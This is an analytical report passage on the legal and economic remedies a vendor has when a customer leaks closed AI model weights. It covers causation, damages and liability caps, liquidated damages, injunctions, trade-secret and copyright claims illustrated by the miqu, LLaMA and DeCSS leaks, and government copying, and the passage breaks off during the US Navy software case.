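A proven breach may not have caused the leak. If a bank forgot to register a visitor in March and hackers stole the weights over the network in June, the missing entry didn't cause the theft. If the bank reported the theft 60 days late, the vendor could claim the extra loss caused by the delay, but that loss would be small if the model had spread within days, as miqu did.

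The bank could also argue that the vendor would have lost the money anyway, for example because another customer had leaked the same model a week earlier. In common-law countries, such as England and the United States, the vendor can't recover losses that it could reasonably have avoided. In a lawsuit over the miqu leak, the customer's lawyer could have asked why Mistral AI didn't demand the removal of the files, and Mistral AI could have answered that a takedown would have achieved little.

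### Could the customer have foreseen it?

Common-law courts generally limit contract damages to losses that follow naturally from the breach or that both parties could reasonably have expected when they signed. French law has a similar limit, but it doesn't protect a party whose breach was deliberate or grossly negligent.

Lost sales are easy to foresee when a confidential model leaks. Under Mistral AI's partner-served terms, the customer acknowledges that knowledge of confidential information could "yield a competitive advantage over others". A customer that accepted this wording couldn't convincingly claim that it never expected a leak to help the vendor's rivals. It could more plausibly claim that it didn't foresee a leak ruining a merger that only the vendor knew about.

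Suppose the bank signs in January for a modest model, and in November the vendor replaces it with one worth ten times as much. The bank could argue that it accepted only the risk of losing the January model. The vendor can avoid this argument by describing the value of each new model in an order form that the bank signs before delivery.

### How much has the vendor lost?

The vendor still has its model after a leak, so it can't simply claim the model's full value. Contract damages are meant to put the vendor where it would have been if the customer had kept its promise. The vendor has to estimate what it would have earned without the leak and subtract what it actually earned.

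Lost licence fees are the most direct evidence of the vendor's loss. If a vendor has 100 on-premises customers that each pay €2 million a year, and 15 leave for a year because of the leak, it loses €30 million in fees, less whatever it saves by not serving them. The vendor can't calculate its loss by multiplying the number of downloads by €2 million, because most people who download a free model would never have bought a licence. Banks and hospitals may be the slowest customers to leave, since their lawyers are unlikely to let them run a stolen model.

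A court could instead award a reasonable royalty, the price that the two sides would have agreed for what the customer did. English courts accept a similar measure for some breaches of confidentiality. It works well if a bank let an unlicensed subsidiary use the model for a year, because the ordinary fee is a good guide. It is little help after a public leak, because no vendor would sell the right to give its closed model to everyone for less than the whole resulting loss, which the court would still have to estimate.

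A vendor can easily prove its development cost from its accounts, but that cost is usually the wrong measure of its loss. A vendor that spent €100 million on training would have spent it even if the customer had kept the model secret. The figure may still help to show what a rival saved by taking the model.

Lead time is probably the best way to value a leak of a vendor's newest model, because a closed model earns less once a comparable model is free. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity in October. Suppose the vendor earns €30 million a month more than it would if an equally good model were free. A leak on the day of release would then cost:

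€30 million × 3 months = €90 million

€30 million × 6.5 months = €195 million

If the leak happened two months after release, only one month of a three-month lead would remain, and the loss would fall to €30 million. The customer would therefore want to show that the leaked copy was old, as miqu was.

The two gaps come from test scores, but a customer may care about other things. A defence contractor that can't use a Chinese model won't switch to one because it scores well, so the vendor's lead with that customer may last longer. But the vendor will probably keep many customers who value its support, which would reduce its loss. The loss could also outlast the lead if a rival learns something from the weights that improves its next model. Each side would need an expert, and the experts' estimates could easily differ by €100 million.

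### Who does the liability cap protect?

A liability cap is a contractual limit on the damages one party can owe the other. Many contracts also exclude indirect losses and lost profits. Long's *The Liability Cap* (2026) describes the usual combination in large companies' service contracts as a cap of 12 months' fees and an exclusion of indirect losses. ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* found this kind of exclusion on 281 of 343 platforms (about 82%), but these are online platforms of many kinds, few of which supply model weights.

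The crucial question after a leak is whether the limits protect the customer as well as the vendor.

| Terms | Whose liability is capped | Can the vendor claim lost profits after a leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere, through a reseller | Only Cohere's, at 12 months' fees | Yes |
| Mistral AI, through a partner | Only Mistral AI's, at 12 months' fees | Yes |
| Mistral AI, commercial terms of September 2026 | Both sides', at 12 months' fees | Apparently not |
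| OpenAI, services agreement of May 2025 | Both sides', at 12 months' fees, with exceptions | Yes, but the cap usually still applies |

In the reseller terms, the liability caps and the bans on claiming lost profits protect only the vendor. Cohere's cap applies to "Cohere's aggregate liability", and Mistral AI's to "our aggregate liability". A customer that broke either contract could owe the full €200 million, if the vendor could prove that loss.

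Mistral AI's partner-served terms also provide that nothing limits either side's liability for breaching the licence, the use restrictions or the confidentiality clause. This currently changes little for the customer, whose liability those terms don't cap. But if a bank negotiated a cap and left the list of exceptions unchanged, it could argue that the cap covers a breach of section 2.5, which contains the specific duty to protect the weights and is not on the list. Mistral AI would answer that the same leak also breached the confidentiality clause, which is on the list.

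A customer that buys directly from Mistral AI may owe far less. According to ConductAtlas, the commercial terms of 25 September 2026 cap each party's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months and bar both sides from claiming lost profits. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms* (2026) reports that a revision effective on 5 August removed the cap's exception for breaches of confidentiality. The summary is machine-generated, and the terms may keep other exceptions, so a lawyer would check Mistral AI's own text.

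If this is right, a bank that leaks a model it got through a reseller could owe €200 million, while one that bought the same model directly could owe €2 million. Mistral AI probably didn't plan this difference. Most customers under the commercial terms presumably use models that Mistral AI hosts, so Mistral AI holds their secrets and gains more from a cap on confidentiality claims. When a customer holds the weights, exempting those claims from the cap would protect Mistral AI instead. The order form for an on-premises deployment could restore that exemption.

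Mistral AI's customer-infrastructure terms require the customer to pay for limiting the damage, and these payments may not count towards the cap, even for direct customers. If the bank has to pay investigators €1 million, Mistral AI could argue that the bank is spending this money to do what it promised, so it doesn't count towards the €2 million cap on damages.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement allows claims for lost profits after a breach of confidentiality but caps the total at 12 months' fees, unless the customer was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. If an ordinary careless leak caused €200 million in lost profits and the customer's fees for 12 months were €2 million, OpenAI could recover at most €2 million. A 2026 summary from ConductAtlas describes a similar cap in OpenAI's business terms. OpenAI's current section on Licensed Materials applies the main agreement's liability limits, so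 the cap would apply to weights if that section covers them.

Large customers rarely accept unlimited liability, but a cap of one year's fees is usually too low for large vendors when their secrets are at stake. A common compromise is to cap both sides' liability at about a year's fees for most breaches and set a higher limit, called a super-cap, for breaches of confidentiality. The super-cap is often a multiple of the annual fee, but nobody outside these deals can say what multiple is usual for closed weights. Five years' fees, or €10 million for this bank, is a reasonable figure to test, but it is not a known market rate.

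A court may refuse to enforce even a clear cap on the customer's liability if the customer's misconduct was serious enough. French courts don't apply caps to deliberate or grossly negligent breaches, and common-law courts often refuse to let a party limit its liability for its own fraud. The vendor therefore has a strong reason to argue that any mistake was gross negligence. Leaving an unencrypted model on a public server for a year might qualify, but installing one security update a week late probably wouldn't.

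### Why the customer's indemnity may not help

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. The customer's indemnities to Cohere, Mistral AI and OpenAI all cover claims by third parties, so none of them makes the customer pay for the vendor's own lost sales. The vendor has to sue for breach of contract to recover those.

A leak could still lead to third-party claims, such as a lawsuit against the vendor by someone harmed by a criminal's use of the model. Cohere's indemnity covers third-party claims connected with any breach of the agreement, and expressly includes claims that the reseller brings against Cohere. If a reseller lost customers and blamed Cohere, the client that leaked the model could have to pay for that dispute too.

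OpenAI's and Mistral AI's indemnities are narrower because they depend mainly on the customer using the products in violation of the terms. A bank that lost the weights to a hacker could argue that the hacker misused them, not the bank. OpenAI also exempts indemnities from its liability cap. A customer could therefore owe OpenAI €10 million for a third party's claim but only €2 million for OpenAI's own, much larger loss.

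A vendor can close this gap by having the customer promise to cover the vendor's own losses if the customer's copy leaks. The clause should also state whether it applies when the customer took reasonable care. Otherwise, the two sides will have the same argument as in the hacked bank example.

### Agreeing on the sum in advance

The vendor and customer can avoid much of the argument over lost profits by agreeing on liquidated damages, a fixed sum for a given breach. The vendor still has to prove the breach and trace the leak, but it doesn't have to prove what the model was worth. Neither Cohere's nor Mistral AI's published terms set such a sum for a leak.

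US law varies by state, but many courts enforce a fixed sum if it was a reasonable forecast of a loss that would be hard to calculate. California, whose law governs Mistral AI's partner-served terms for US customers, generally enforces such a sum between businesses unless the customer shows that it was unreasonable when the parties signed. Leaked weights are hard to value, which helps the vendor defend a fixed sum.

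English courts refuse to enforce an agreed sum for breach if it is out of all proportion to the vendor's legitimate interest in performance. That interest may go beyond compensation when the vendor is protecting a secret, so the sum doesn't have to match the expected loss. French judges can reduce a clearly excessive sum or raise one that is absurdly low, and the parties can't remove this power by contract. A customer in France therefore can't be sure that a token sum in the licence will cap what it owes for a leak that costs the vendor €200 million.

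A single price for every breach is easy to attack, because a bank shouldn't pay the same for a late report as for a public leak. A graded schedule is easier to defend:

| Event | Example of a fixed sum |
|---|---|
| The customer reports an incident more than 24 hours late | €100,000 |
| The customer keeps a copy on an unapproved machine, but nobody outside gets it | €250,000 |
| The model becomes public while it still leads the open models | €20 million |
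| The model becomes public after an open model has caught up | €1 million |

These amounts are illustrative, and the vendor should keep a record of how it set its own. The contract also has to exempt the schedule from the liability cap, or the vendor could win €20 million under the schedule and collect only €2 million.

### Court orders and unpaid fees

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, can be more useful to the vendor than damages if the leaked copy hasn't spread. A judge could order the customer to stop using the model, delete stray copies, preserve its logs and identify anyone who received the file. A cap on damages normally doesn't prevent such an order. Disobeying an injunction is riskier than breaching a contract, because English and American judges can punish it as contempt of court, and a French judge can impose a payment for each day of disobedience.

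OpenAI's agreement has the customer acknowledge that damages alone wouldn't be enough after a disclosure. This helps OpenAI ask for an injunction, but the judge still decides whether to grant it. Cohere requires lawsuits to take place in Toronto but keeps the right to seek an injunction over confidentiality in any appropriate country, so if a laptop holding the model is in Singapore, Cohere can go straight to a court there. Mistral AI's partner-served terms send disputes to Paris, or to Santa Clara County in California for US customers, without a similar exception, so Mistral AI might lose time arguing over whether a judge where the model is held can act.

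Once the weights are on a public website, an order against the bank can't make strangers delete them, but it may still get the vendor the logs it needs to prove its claim.

The remedies that Mistral AI has after an audit, unpaid fees and the destruction of unauthorised copies, don't require proof of lost sales. Suppose the bank pays €2 million a year to run the model on eight servers, but an auditor finds that it ran ten for 18 months. At €250,000 a server, it owes:

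2 extra servers × €250,000 × 1.5 years = €750,000

The contract does not set an amount the customer must pay for releasing the model to the public. If the customer ignores an order to destroy its copies, the vendor will probably need a court to enforce the order.

### What a €200 million leak could bring back

The average recovery, before legal costs, is the chance of proving the case multiplied by the smallest of three amounts:

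chance of proof × smallest of (proved loss, cap, customer's assets plus insurance)

Suppose the vendor has an 80% chance of tracing the leak to the customer, a 70% chance of then proving a breach and a 90% chance of proving that the breach caused the loss. Its overall chance is about 50%:

80% × 70% × 90% ≈ 50%

The table assumes that the vendor can prove the full €200 million. The clinic has assets of €3 million and insurance that would pay another €5 million.

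| Customer and contract | Most the vendor could collect | Average recovery | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank, cap of one year's fees | €2 million | €1 million | 0.5% |
| Large bank, higher limit of five years' fees | €10 million | €5 million | 2.5% |
| Small clinic, no cap | €8 million | €4 million | 2% |
| Large bank, no cap | €200 million | €100 million | 50% |

If a lawsuit costs the vendor €1.5 million that it can't recover from the customer, suing under the one-year cap loses money on average. A bank that knows this can offer a small settlement.

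The expert dispute over lead time matters only for the uncapped bank, because under the five-year limit the vendor collects no more by proving €200 million than by proving €10 million. The wording of the duty also matters much more without a cap. A firm promise to prevent leaks might remove the doubt about the breach and raise the chance of success to 72%. This would add €44 million to the average recovery from the uncapped bank, but only €440,000 under the one-year cap.

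The vendor should also check which company signs the licence. A large bank may sign through a subsidiary that owns little more than some servers, and the vendor could then collect about as much as it would from the clinic. A guarantee from the parent company would fix this.

### When the threat of damages stops working

The vendor would rather prevent a leak than sue over one, but increasing a customer's liability makes it more careful only until the liability reaches the most it could lose. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed people and companies that could cause more harm than they could pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have. A liability cap should have the same effect on a rich customer, since the customer can't lose more than the cap.

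Suppose that extra security controls cost the customer €250,000 a year and reduce the yearly chance of a leak from 3% to 1%. Assume that the vendor always proves its case, and that a customer with these controls has met any duty of care. If the customer promised to prevent leaks, the controls lower its yearly chance of having to pay the vendor from 3% to 1%. If it promised only to take care, they lower that chance from 3% to zero, because a careful customer owes nothing for the leaks that still happen.

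| Customer and contract | Most the customer could lose | Yearly saving from controls, promise to prevent leaks | Yearly saving from controls, promise to take care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank, cap of one year's fees | €2 million | €40,000 | €60,000 |
| Small clinic, no cap | €3 million | €60,000 | €90,000 |
| Large bank, limit of five years' fees | €10 million | €200,000 | €300,000 |
| Large bank, no cap | €200 million | €4 million | €6 million |

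The one-year cap gives the bank far too little reason to spend €250,000 on controls that would save the vendor an average of €4 million a year. The five-year cap gives it enough reason only if the bank promised to take care. This matches Shavell's result that liability for carelessness alone can lead a defendant to take proper care even when it couldn't pay for all the harm, because taking care lets it avoid liability entirely.

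The advantage is fragile, because if the vendor could prove its case only half the time, every saving would halve and the five-year limit would be too low under either promise. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, argues that the comparison between the two rules changes if care costs money instead of effort, which is what Shavell had assumed. Security does cost money, but the effect in this example is small. The vendor could collect €250,000 less from the clinic, which with a 1% chance of a leak is worth €2,500 a year.

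The table leaves out the bank's other reasons to be careful: it keeps its own secrets on the same network, its regulator would ask questions after a theft, and the bank could lose access to the model. The bank may therefore take some precautions even under a low cap, but the cap gives it little reason to pay for controls that protect only the vendor's file.

Insurance increases what the vendor can collect, but it doesn't necessarily make the customer more careful. The clinic's €5 million policy counts towards the vendor's recovery in the earlier table, but the insurer would bear that loss, not the clinic. The clinic also has little reason to insure against the whole loss. If it bought €200 million of cover, 98.5% of the premium would go towards losses it couldn't have paid anyway, because it has only €3 million of its own.

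A vendor can use the licence to require the customer to carry insurance against a leak. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. An insurer can check whether the customer encrypts the weights and requires two people to approve an export, but it can't easily tell whether anyone reads the alerts at night. Giving the insurer the results of custody audits would help, as would a deductible. The vendor should also check the policy's exclusions, because cyber insurance often doesn't cover promises that go beyond ordinary legal liability, or the value of stolen intellectual property.

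Compulsory insurance may also keep out customers who can't afford it. That could be good, since Shavell's model shows that people with few assets take on too many risky activities. His example is a power company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Similarly, a clinic with €3 million might accept custody of a model whose leak would cost €200 million, because the clinic can't lose more than it has. But the vendor can refuse to deliver the weights, whereas the power company's neighbours may have no say in whether it builds the plant.

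## What claims reach the person who leaked a model and those who downloaded it?

A licence binds only the companies that agree to it, so a vendor can't enforce it against a stranger who downloads a leaked model. Even the engineer who uploaded the file usually has a contract only with their employer. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that developers often have no valid contract with the people they would want to sue, even when they publish a model with terms attached. Someone who gets a closed model from a message board may never have seen any terms.

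To bring a claim against the leaker or the downloaders, the vendor needs a law that applies to everyone. Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner keeps secret, and copyright protects original works against copying. Trade-secret law works best in the first hours or days, before the model has spread. Copyright would still apply after that, but it may not cover weights at all.

### What a trade-secret claim requires

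In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets trade secret owners sue in federal court. Under the definition in the U.S. Code (2021), the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The EU adopted a directive on trade secrets that year. Its definition, reproduced in *The Trade Secrets Directive* (2024), is much the same and requires "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to protect the secret.

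Closed weights should easily pass the test of value, since rivals would pay for them and can't look them up. A defendant is more likely to argue that the vendor's precautions were inadequate.

The vendor must also show that the defendant obtained, used or disclosed the secret wrongfully. US law covers anyone who acquires a secret and knows, or has reason to know, that another person got it by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breaking a duty of secrecy. The EU rule also covers people who ought to have known. A company that independently trains a similar model is not liable under either law.

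A US judge can order the defendant to stop using the secret and to pay for the vendor's loss, plus any of the defendant's gains not counted in that loss. If the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously, the judge can add up to twice that amount. In extraordinary cases, a judge can have officers seize a device without warning its owner, which could save the secret if an employee has copied the weights but not yet uploaded them. The EU directive provides for injunctions, destruction of infringing goods and damages, but doesn't provide for multiplying damages as US law does. If someone began using a secret innocently, a European court can let them pay compensation instead of stopping.

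### How the vendor's own contracts could defeat the claim

Turret Labs licensed its Dock EnRoll software to Lufthansa, whose freight forwarders also used it. In *Turret Labs v. CargoSprint*, Turret brought a trade-secret claim alleging that a competitor had improperly gained access to the software and copied how it worked. In 2022, the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected the claim before Turret could present evidence about what the competitor had done. Turret had restricted access to its servers, but the claim failed because neither Lufthansa nor the forwarders had a contractual duty to Turret to keep the software confidential, according to King & Spalding's *2nd Circ. Ruling Highlights Risks In Trade Secret Licenses*.

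A vendor of closed weights would point out an important difference from Dock EnRoll, whose users could all see what it did. Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Rejects DTSA Claim Due to Weak Software Licensing Agreement* quotes the court's emphasis on this. A nurse who types questions into a model does not see its weights, so a court should care less about the nurse's contract than about the contracts of the people who can open the weights file.

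The gap in Turret's contracts would matter a great deal, though, if it affected those people. Mistral AI could show a judge the written undertakings that its partner-served terms require from a customer's staff, even if it can't easily enforce them. Cohere's confidentiality clause would also help, while OpenAI would have to rely on its main agreement. Google's list of locked rooms, logs and escorts would probably be the best evidence.

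A vendor's weakest contract can damage its claim over a leak from a different customer. Suppose that 99 customers promise secrecy and one bank negotiates that promise out of its contract. If the model leaks from a hospital with a strict contract, a rival could argue that the vendor had given the same secret to someone who was free to disclose it. The vendor would have to produce the bank's contract in court, even if it had been private until then.

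Unused audit rights are a less serious problem. A defendant could argue that a vendor earning millions from a model should have spent €60,000 on an audit. The vendor could reply that the law requires only reasonable measures, and that in the earlier example a yearly audit caught only about 12% of copying. The vendor's position would be much weaker if it had audited the customer, found the weights on an open network drive and done nothing because it didn't want to lose the account. The audit report would prove that the vendor knew about the weakness.

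These arguments mainly help strangers and rivals. A customer that promised to keep the weights confidential and then leaked them has generally broken that promise even if a court decides the weights weren't a trade secret.

### Whether a secret survives on the internet

The best-known case on such claims involved DVDs. The film and electronics industries scrambled the discs with a system called CSS, gave each licensed manufacturer its own key and required all of them to keep the technology confidential. DeCSS, a program that defeated CSS, appeared online on 6 October 1999. According to the association that licensed CSS, DeCSS contained the key of one manufacturer, Xing, which pointed to the source of the leak much as a customer's watermark would in leaked model weights.

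The industry's lawyers sent 66 letters in November demanding that websites remove DeCSS, and about 25 of the sites came down. The association sued in late December. By then it had found the program, or links to it, on at least 118 web pages in 11 US states and 11 countries. The trial judge nevertheless ordered the defendants to stop posting it, reasoning that otherwise thieves would have an incentive to publish secrets as fast as possible.

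One defendant, Andrew Bunner, appealed. The California Supreme Court's *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003) held that free-speech rights didn't rule out such an order if trade-secret law justified it. The California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Ass'n Inc. v. Bunner* (2004) then decided that trade-secret law did not justify one. The association had no evidence that CSS was still secret when Bunner posted the program, and by the time it sued, anyone interested could get a copy, so an order against disclosure would not have kept anything secret.

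The ruling still leaves room for claims against leakers. The judges wrote that an obscure or brief posting doesn't necessarily end secrecy if potential competitors haven't learned the information. They accepted that the original thief could still owe damages after publication, and that a court might restrain a thief who had gained a head start. They were reviewing a temporary order on a limited record and did not finally decide whether CSS was a trade secret.

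A vendor could argue that a leaked model falls within the exception for brief postings, because a 140 GB file takes about three hours to download on a home connection of 100 megabits per second. If the vendor got the file removed within an hour, few home users would have a complete copy. But a competitor with a data-centre line could have one in two minutes, and competitors matter most under the court's test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that Microsoft released its WizardLM 2 model without a required safety test and deleted it a few hours later, but that people had already downloaded it and uploaded it elsewhere.

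A more recent Chinese case suggests that the undisclosed part of a secret can still be protected after a partial leak. A former employee of a New Zealand diagnostics company took its method for purifying a protein to a Chinese firm, and they disclosed part of it in patent applications. China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025) reports that the court upheld an award of 1.8 million yuan and held that scattered facts in public sources did not prove the complete method was public. By analogy, if only a quantised model leaks, the vendor could argue that the more accurate original is still secret, but that secret could be worth little because the quantised copy may be nearly as good.

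### Four people after a leak

**The employee who uploads the file** is the easiest to sue. The employee knew that the weights were confidential, published them without permission, and can't escape damages because the weights are now public. Under the EU directive, an employee who caused the loss of secrecy can't rely on it to have an injunction lifted. The vendor can bring these claims without having a contract with the employee, but it may recover little. If the leak costs €200 million and the employee owns €200,000, the vendor gets back at most 0.1% of its loss.

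**A merely careless customer** is at greater risk from a contract claim than from a trade-secret claim. If hackers steal the weights from a bank, the bank still obtained them lawfully and didn't give them to anyone. The vendor could argue that extreme carelessness amounts to disclosing the file, but an ordinary security lapse falls well short of that. The vendor might add a trade-secret claim anyway to get around the contract's liability cap, but a cap that covers every claim connected with the licence would probably still apply.

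**A rival that knows where the weights came from** is the defendant a vendor would most like to sue, because it can pay. Suppose a rival downloads the weights on the first day, when only a few people have them, and saves €60 million in training costs by building on them. A US court could order it to pay the €60 million and, if its conduct was wilful and malicious, up to €120 million more. Training costs are usually the wrong measure in a contract claim against the customer, but the court can use them here because it can look at what the rival gained.

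A rival that waits a month before taking the weights can argue that they were already public. The vendor should therefore write to its main competitors as soon as it learns of a leak. The letter makes it difficult for them to claim later that they didn't know the weights had been leaked, though it doesn't prove that anyone used them.

Proving that a rival used a model is hard when the rival runs it privately. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court dealt with this sensibly in a dispute between Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, and the company Yiruike over a model that turns faces into cartoons. Yiruike had launched a very similar effect seven weeks after Douyin's. According to China IP Law Update, the court compared the two models, found their structure and parameters highly similar, and ruled against Yiruike partly because it couldn't show that it had developed its own. It is fair to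 ask a rival for training records, because a company that developed its own model should have them.

**A member of the public who downloads the model later** probably isn't liable. The judges in *Bunner* worried that holding such people liable could make almost anyone liable for passing on a secret that had been in the news, and wrote that trade-secret law isn't designed to do that. A hobbyist who gets the file on the first day and knows where it came from is more likely to be liable, but suing would cost the vendor far more than it could collect.

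### Does copyright cover weights?

Copyright would fill this gap if it covered model weights, because it protects published works as well as secret ones and applies to people who never signed an agreement. But US copyright requires a human author, and training software sets the weights automatically, even though engineers choose the data and the method. Henderson and Lemley conclude that weights are probably unprotected for this reason. They add that weights are functional, and copyright doesn't cover a process or method of operation.

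A vendor's best reply is to compare weights with object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Copyright protects object code even though a machine produces it and few people can read it. Someone who downloads a model copies the whole file, as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas weights are not. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether the trainers' choices of data, algorithms and parameters make them authors.

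Official decisions since then have mostly favoured the sceptics, but none in the United States has settled the point:

| Decision or position | What it covers | Bearing on a vendor's claim |
|---|---|---|
| US Copyright Office report, January 2025 | Works generated entirely by AI | No copyright without a human author, though the report is about outputs |
| Beijing Intellectual Property Court, March 2025 | The structure and parameters of Douyin's model | Protection under unfair-competition law, not copyright |
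| *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which the US Supreme Court declined to hear in March 2026 | An image with a machine named as its only author | A human author is essential |

Neal & Leroy's *Taking a Closer Look* summarises the Copyright Office's report, and National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) covers the Chinese ruling. Reed Smith's *DOJ files SCOTUS brief opposing Thaler's bid* (2026) reports that the US government defended the human-author rule before the Supreme Court in *Thaler*, and Ham reports that on 2 March the court declined to hear the case. But Thaler had told the Copyright Office that a machine made his image by itself, whereas a vendor would name its engineers as authors, and a judge would have to decide whether they contributed enough to qualify.

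Of the three rulings, only the Beijing one is about a developer's claim to its own weights. It still gave Douyin a remedy, based on the company's investment and on business ethics. A vendor might try the same argument in China against a rival that used leaked weights, even after they became public, but it would be of little use against a hobbyist who isn't competing with anyone.

A developer could also argue that its weights contain copies of training material it owns, but it has reason to be cautious, because songwriters and publishers make nearly the same argument when they sue developers for copying their works. The US Copyright Office accepted in a draft report that weights can contain copies of works a model has memorised, according to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases "Pre-Publication Version" of Report on Copyright Issues*. A Munich court's preliminary ruling in July 2026,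 in a case the music-rights society GEMA brought against Suno, prompted the article *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026). If courts accept that weights can contain copies, a songwriter could have a copyright claim over a leaked model while its developer has none.

Copyright is more likely to protect the software that runs a model than the weights, but that software is easy to replace. Meta announced its LLaMA model on 24 February 2023, and by 10 March an independent programmer had published different software to run it. Meta had made its own code public, which helped the programmer, but the episode shows why a thief with the weights doesn't need the vendor's program for long.

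### What Meta's takedown notices removed

The LLaMA leak is also the best evidence of what copyright notices can do. Meta gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. On 3 March 2023, someone shared them on 4chan as a torrent, a way of distributing a file in which downloaders' computers send pieces of it to one another. According to Analytics India Magazine, the leaker left a unique identifier in the files.

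Meta began sending takedown requests within days, and Hugging Face removed the copies that Meta identified. On 20 March, a contractor acting for Meta sent the software-hosting site GitHub a notice about llama-dl, a project with a script for downloading the weights. In the notice, which GitHub published (Meta, 2023), the contractor claimed that Meta was the "copyright owner and/or the owner of exclusive rights" in LLaMA. The contractor also alleged that most copies of the project infringed too, so GitHub disabled 403 repositories (project folders).

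These removals didn't affect the torrent, which has no central site to receive a notice. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually gave up as the model spread and people contested its requests. That July, Meta released Llama 2 with weights that anyone could download, which left it little reason to pursue copies of the leaked model.

The notices worked on websites because the hosts didn't first decide whether copyright covers weights. The sender swears only that it is authorised to act for the owner. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice*, the material then returns after 10 to 14 days unless the owner sues. A vendor with a doubtful copyright could therefore keep the file off the site for about two weeks, but would then have to defend its claim in court or let the file return. That delay could be valuable on the day a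 model leaks but almost worthless a month later.

Meta could also have had trouble winning a trade-secret claim. In June 2023, two US senators wrote to its chief executive that its vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). A defendant would have quoted the letter to argue that Meta had not taken reasonable measures to keep the weights secret, although the senators were not ruling on a legal claim.

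### When a leak is a crime

Stealing a trade secret can also be a federal crime in the United States, with up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign power. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains that in an ordinary theft, prosecutors must show that the thief knew the act would hurt the owner and benefit someone else. An administrator who sells the weights to a rival would meet this test. The crime would be harder to prove against an over-enthusiastic employee like the one behind the miqu leak, and a bank that is merely careless does not commit it.

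A vendor may want a prosecution mainly because police can search homes and demand records, which helps identify a leaker. But prosecutors decide whether to bring the case, and imprisoning the leaker does not recover the leaked weights.

### What a court can order and what it can get back

A judge can give orders only to people whom the vendor can find and the court can reach. Twitter had to find such a person in March 2023, when an anonymous user posted some of its source code on GitHub. GitHub removed the code, and Twitter sought a subpoena for the user's contact details, internet addresses and access history, according to Tech Newsday's *GitHub removes Twitter's source code repository after DCMA request* (2023). Such records can identify a user, but they may not help if the user gave a false email address and hid their internet address.

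| Where the copy is | What a court can order | What the vendor can get back |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's laptop | Seizure or deletion, and a list of people who received the file | That copy, and perhaps some names |
| A rival's data centre | An end to its use, deletion and payment | Money and some of its lead, but not what the rival's engineers learned |
| A public website | Removal, and the uploader's account details | Nothing from the people who have already downloaded it |
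| A torrent | Deletion by any user the vendor can identify | Almost nothing while others keep sharing |

Claims are harder to enforce across borders. US trade-secret law can apply to conduct abroad if the offender is American or did part of the act in the United States, but a foreign court still has to help enforce the judgment. The suspected author of DeCSS lived in Norway. The program disappeared from his website in early November 1999, and a link to it was back by 11 December.

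Near-perfect enforcement would still fail against a model that many people have. Suppose that 1,000 people download the weights and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting them after a court order. About ten copies would survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about one in 23,000:

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.004%

One surviving copy is enough to start a new torrent, and during the miqu leak a Hugging Face user was already planning to share the model that way. A vendor would do better to spend its legal budget on the few companies that could build a business on the weights, because they have offices, assets and a reason to obey court orders.

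## What changes when the customer is a government or works for one?

A vendor can ask a judge to stop a bank from making unlicensed copies of a model, but if a US federal agency makes them, the vendor can usually ask only for money. Government purchasing rules also cancel some of the licence terms the vendor would rely on. US federal law is a useful example because two software companies have taken large copying disputes through the courts. Neither case involved AI models, and other countries have their own rules.

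### One court, and only money

*Patent and copyright cases* (28 U.S.C. § 1498) covers works that the federal government copies without permission. The copyright owner may sue only the United States, and only in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government. The owner can recover "reasonable and entire compensation", usually a fair licence fee. *27.201-1 General*, in the government's purchasing rules (the Federal Acquisition Regulation), confirms that no injunction is available.

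A judge can't order the Navy to switch off a program it copied, but can make the Navy pay for it. The idea comes from compulsory purchase, where a landowner can't stop the government from building a road across a field, but the government has to pay for the land.

The owner has three years to sue over each infringement, not counting any time the agency spends considering a written claim. The section excludes claims that arise abroad, so it might not cover copies an agency made at a base in Germany.

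Section 1498 would be less useful to a vendor of closed weights than to an ordinary software company. It covers copyright and patents but not trade secrets, and weights may not be copyrightable. It also provides compensation only for copying by the government or on its behalf. If a hacker stole the weights from an agency, the vendor would have to argue that the agency had broken its contract.

The vendor may not have a contract with the agency, because resellers handle many government sales. In the Navy case below, both sides accepted that the software company had no express contract with the United States. Cohere would be in a better position, because its terms grant the licence directly to the client even when a reseller makes the sale.

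### The Navy's 429,000 copies

Bitmanagement, a German company, makes BS Contact Geo, a program for viewing terrain and buildings in 3D. Between 2006 and 2012, the US Navy bought 119 licences through a reseller, each covering one computer, for $36,480 in total.

Users normally had to contact Bitmanagement for a key to activate the program. The Navy couldn't allow that on its secure network, so Bitmanagement supplied keys that worked on any machine, along with an installer for bulk use. In 2011 the two sides agreed by email that the Navy could install the program widely if a tracking program called Flexera limited how many people used it at once.

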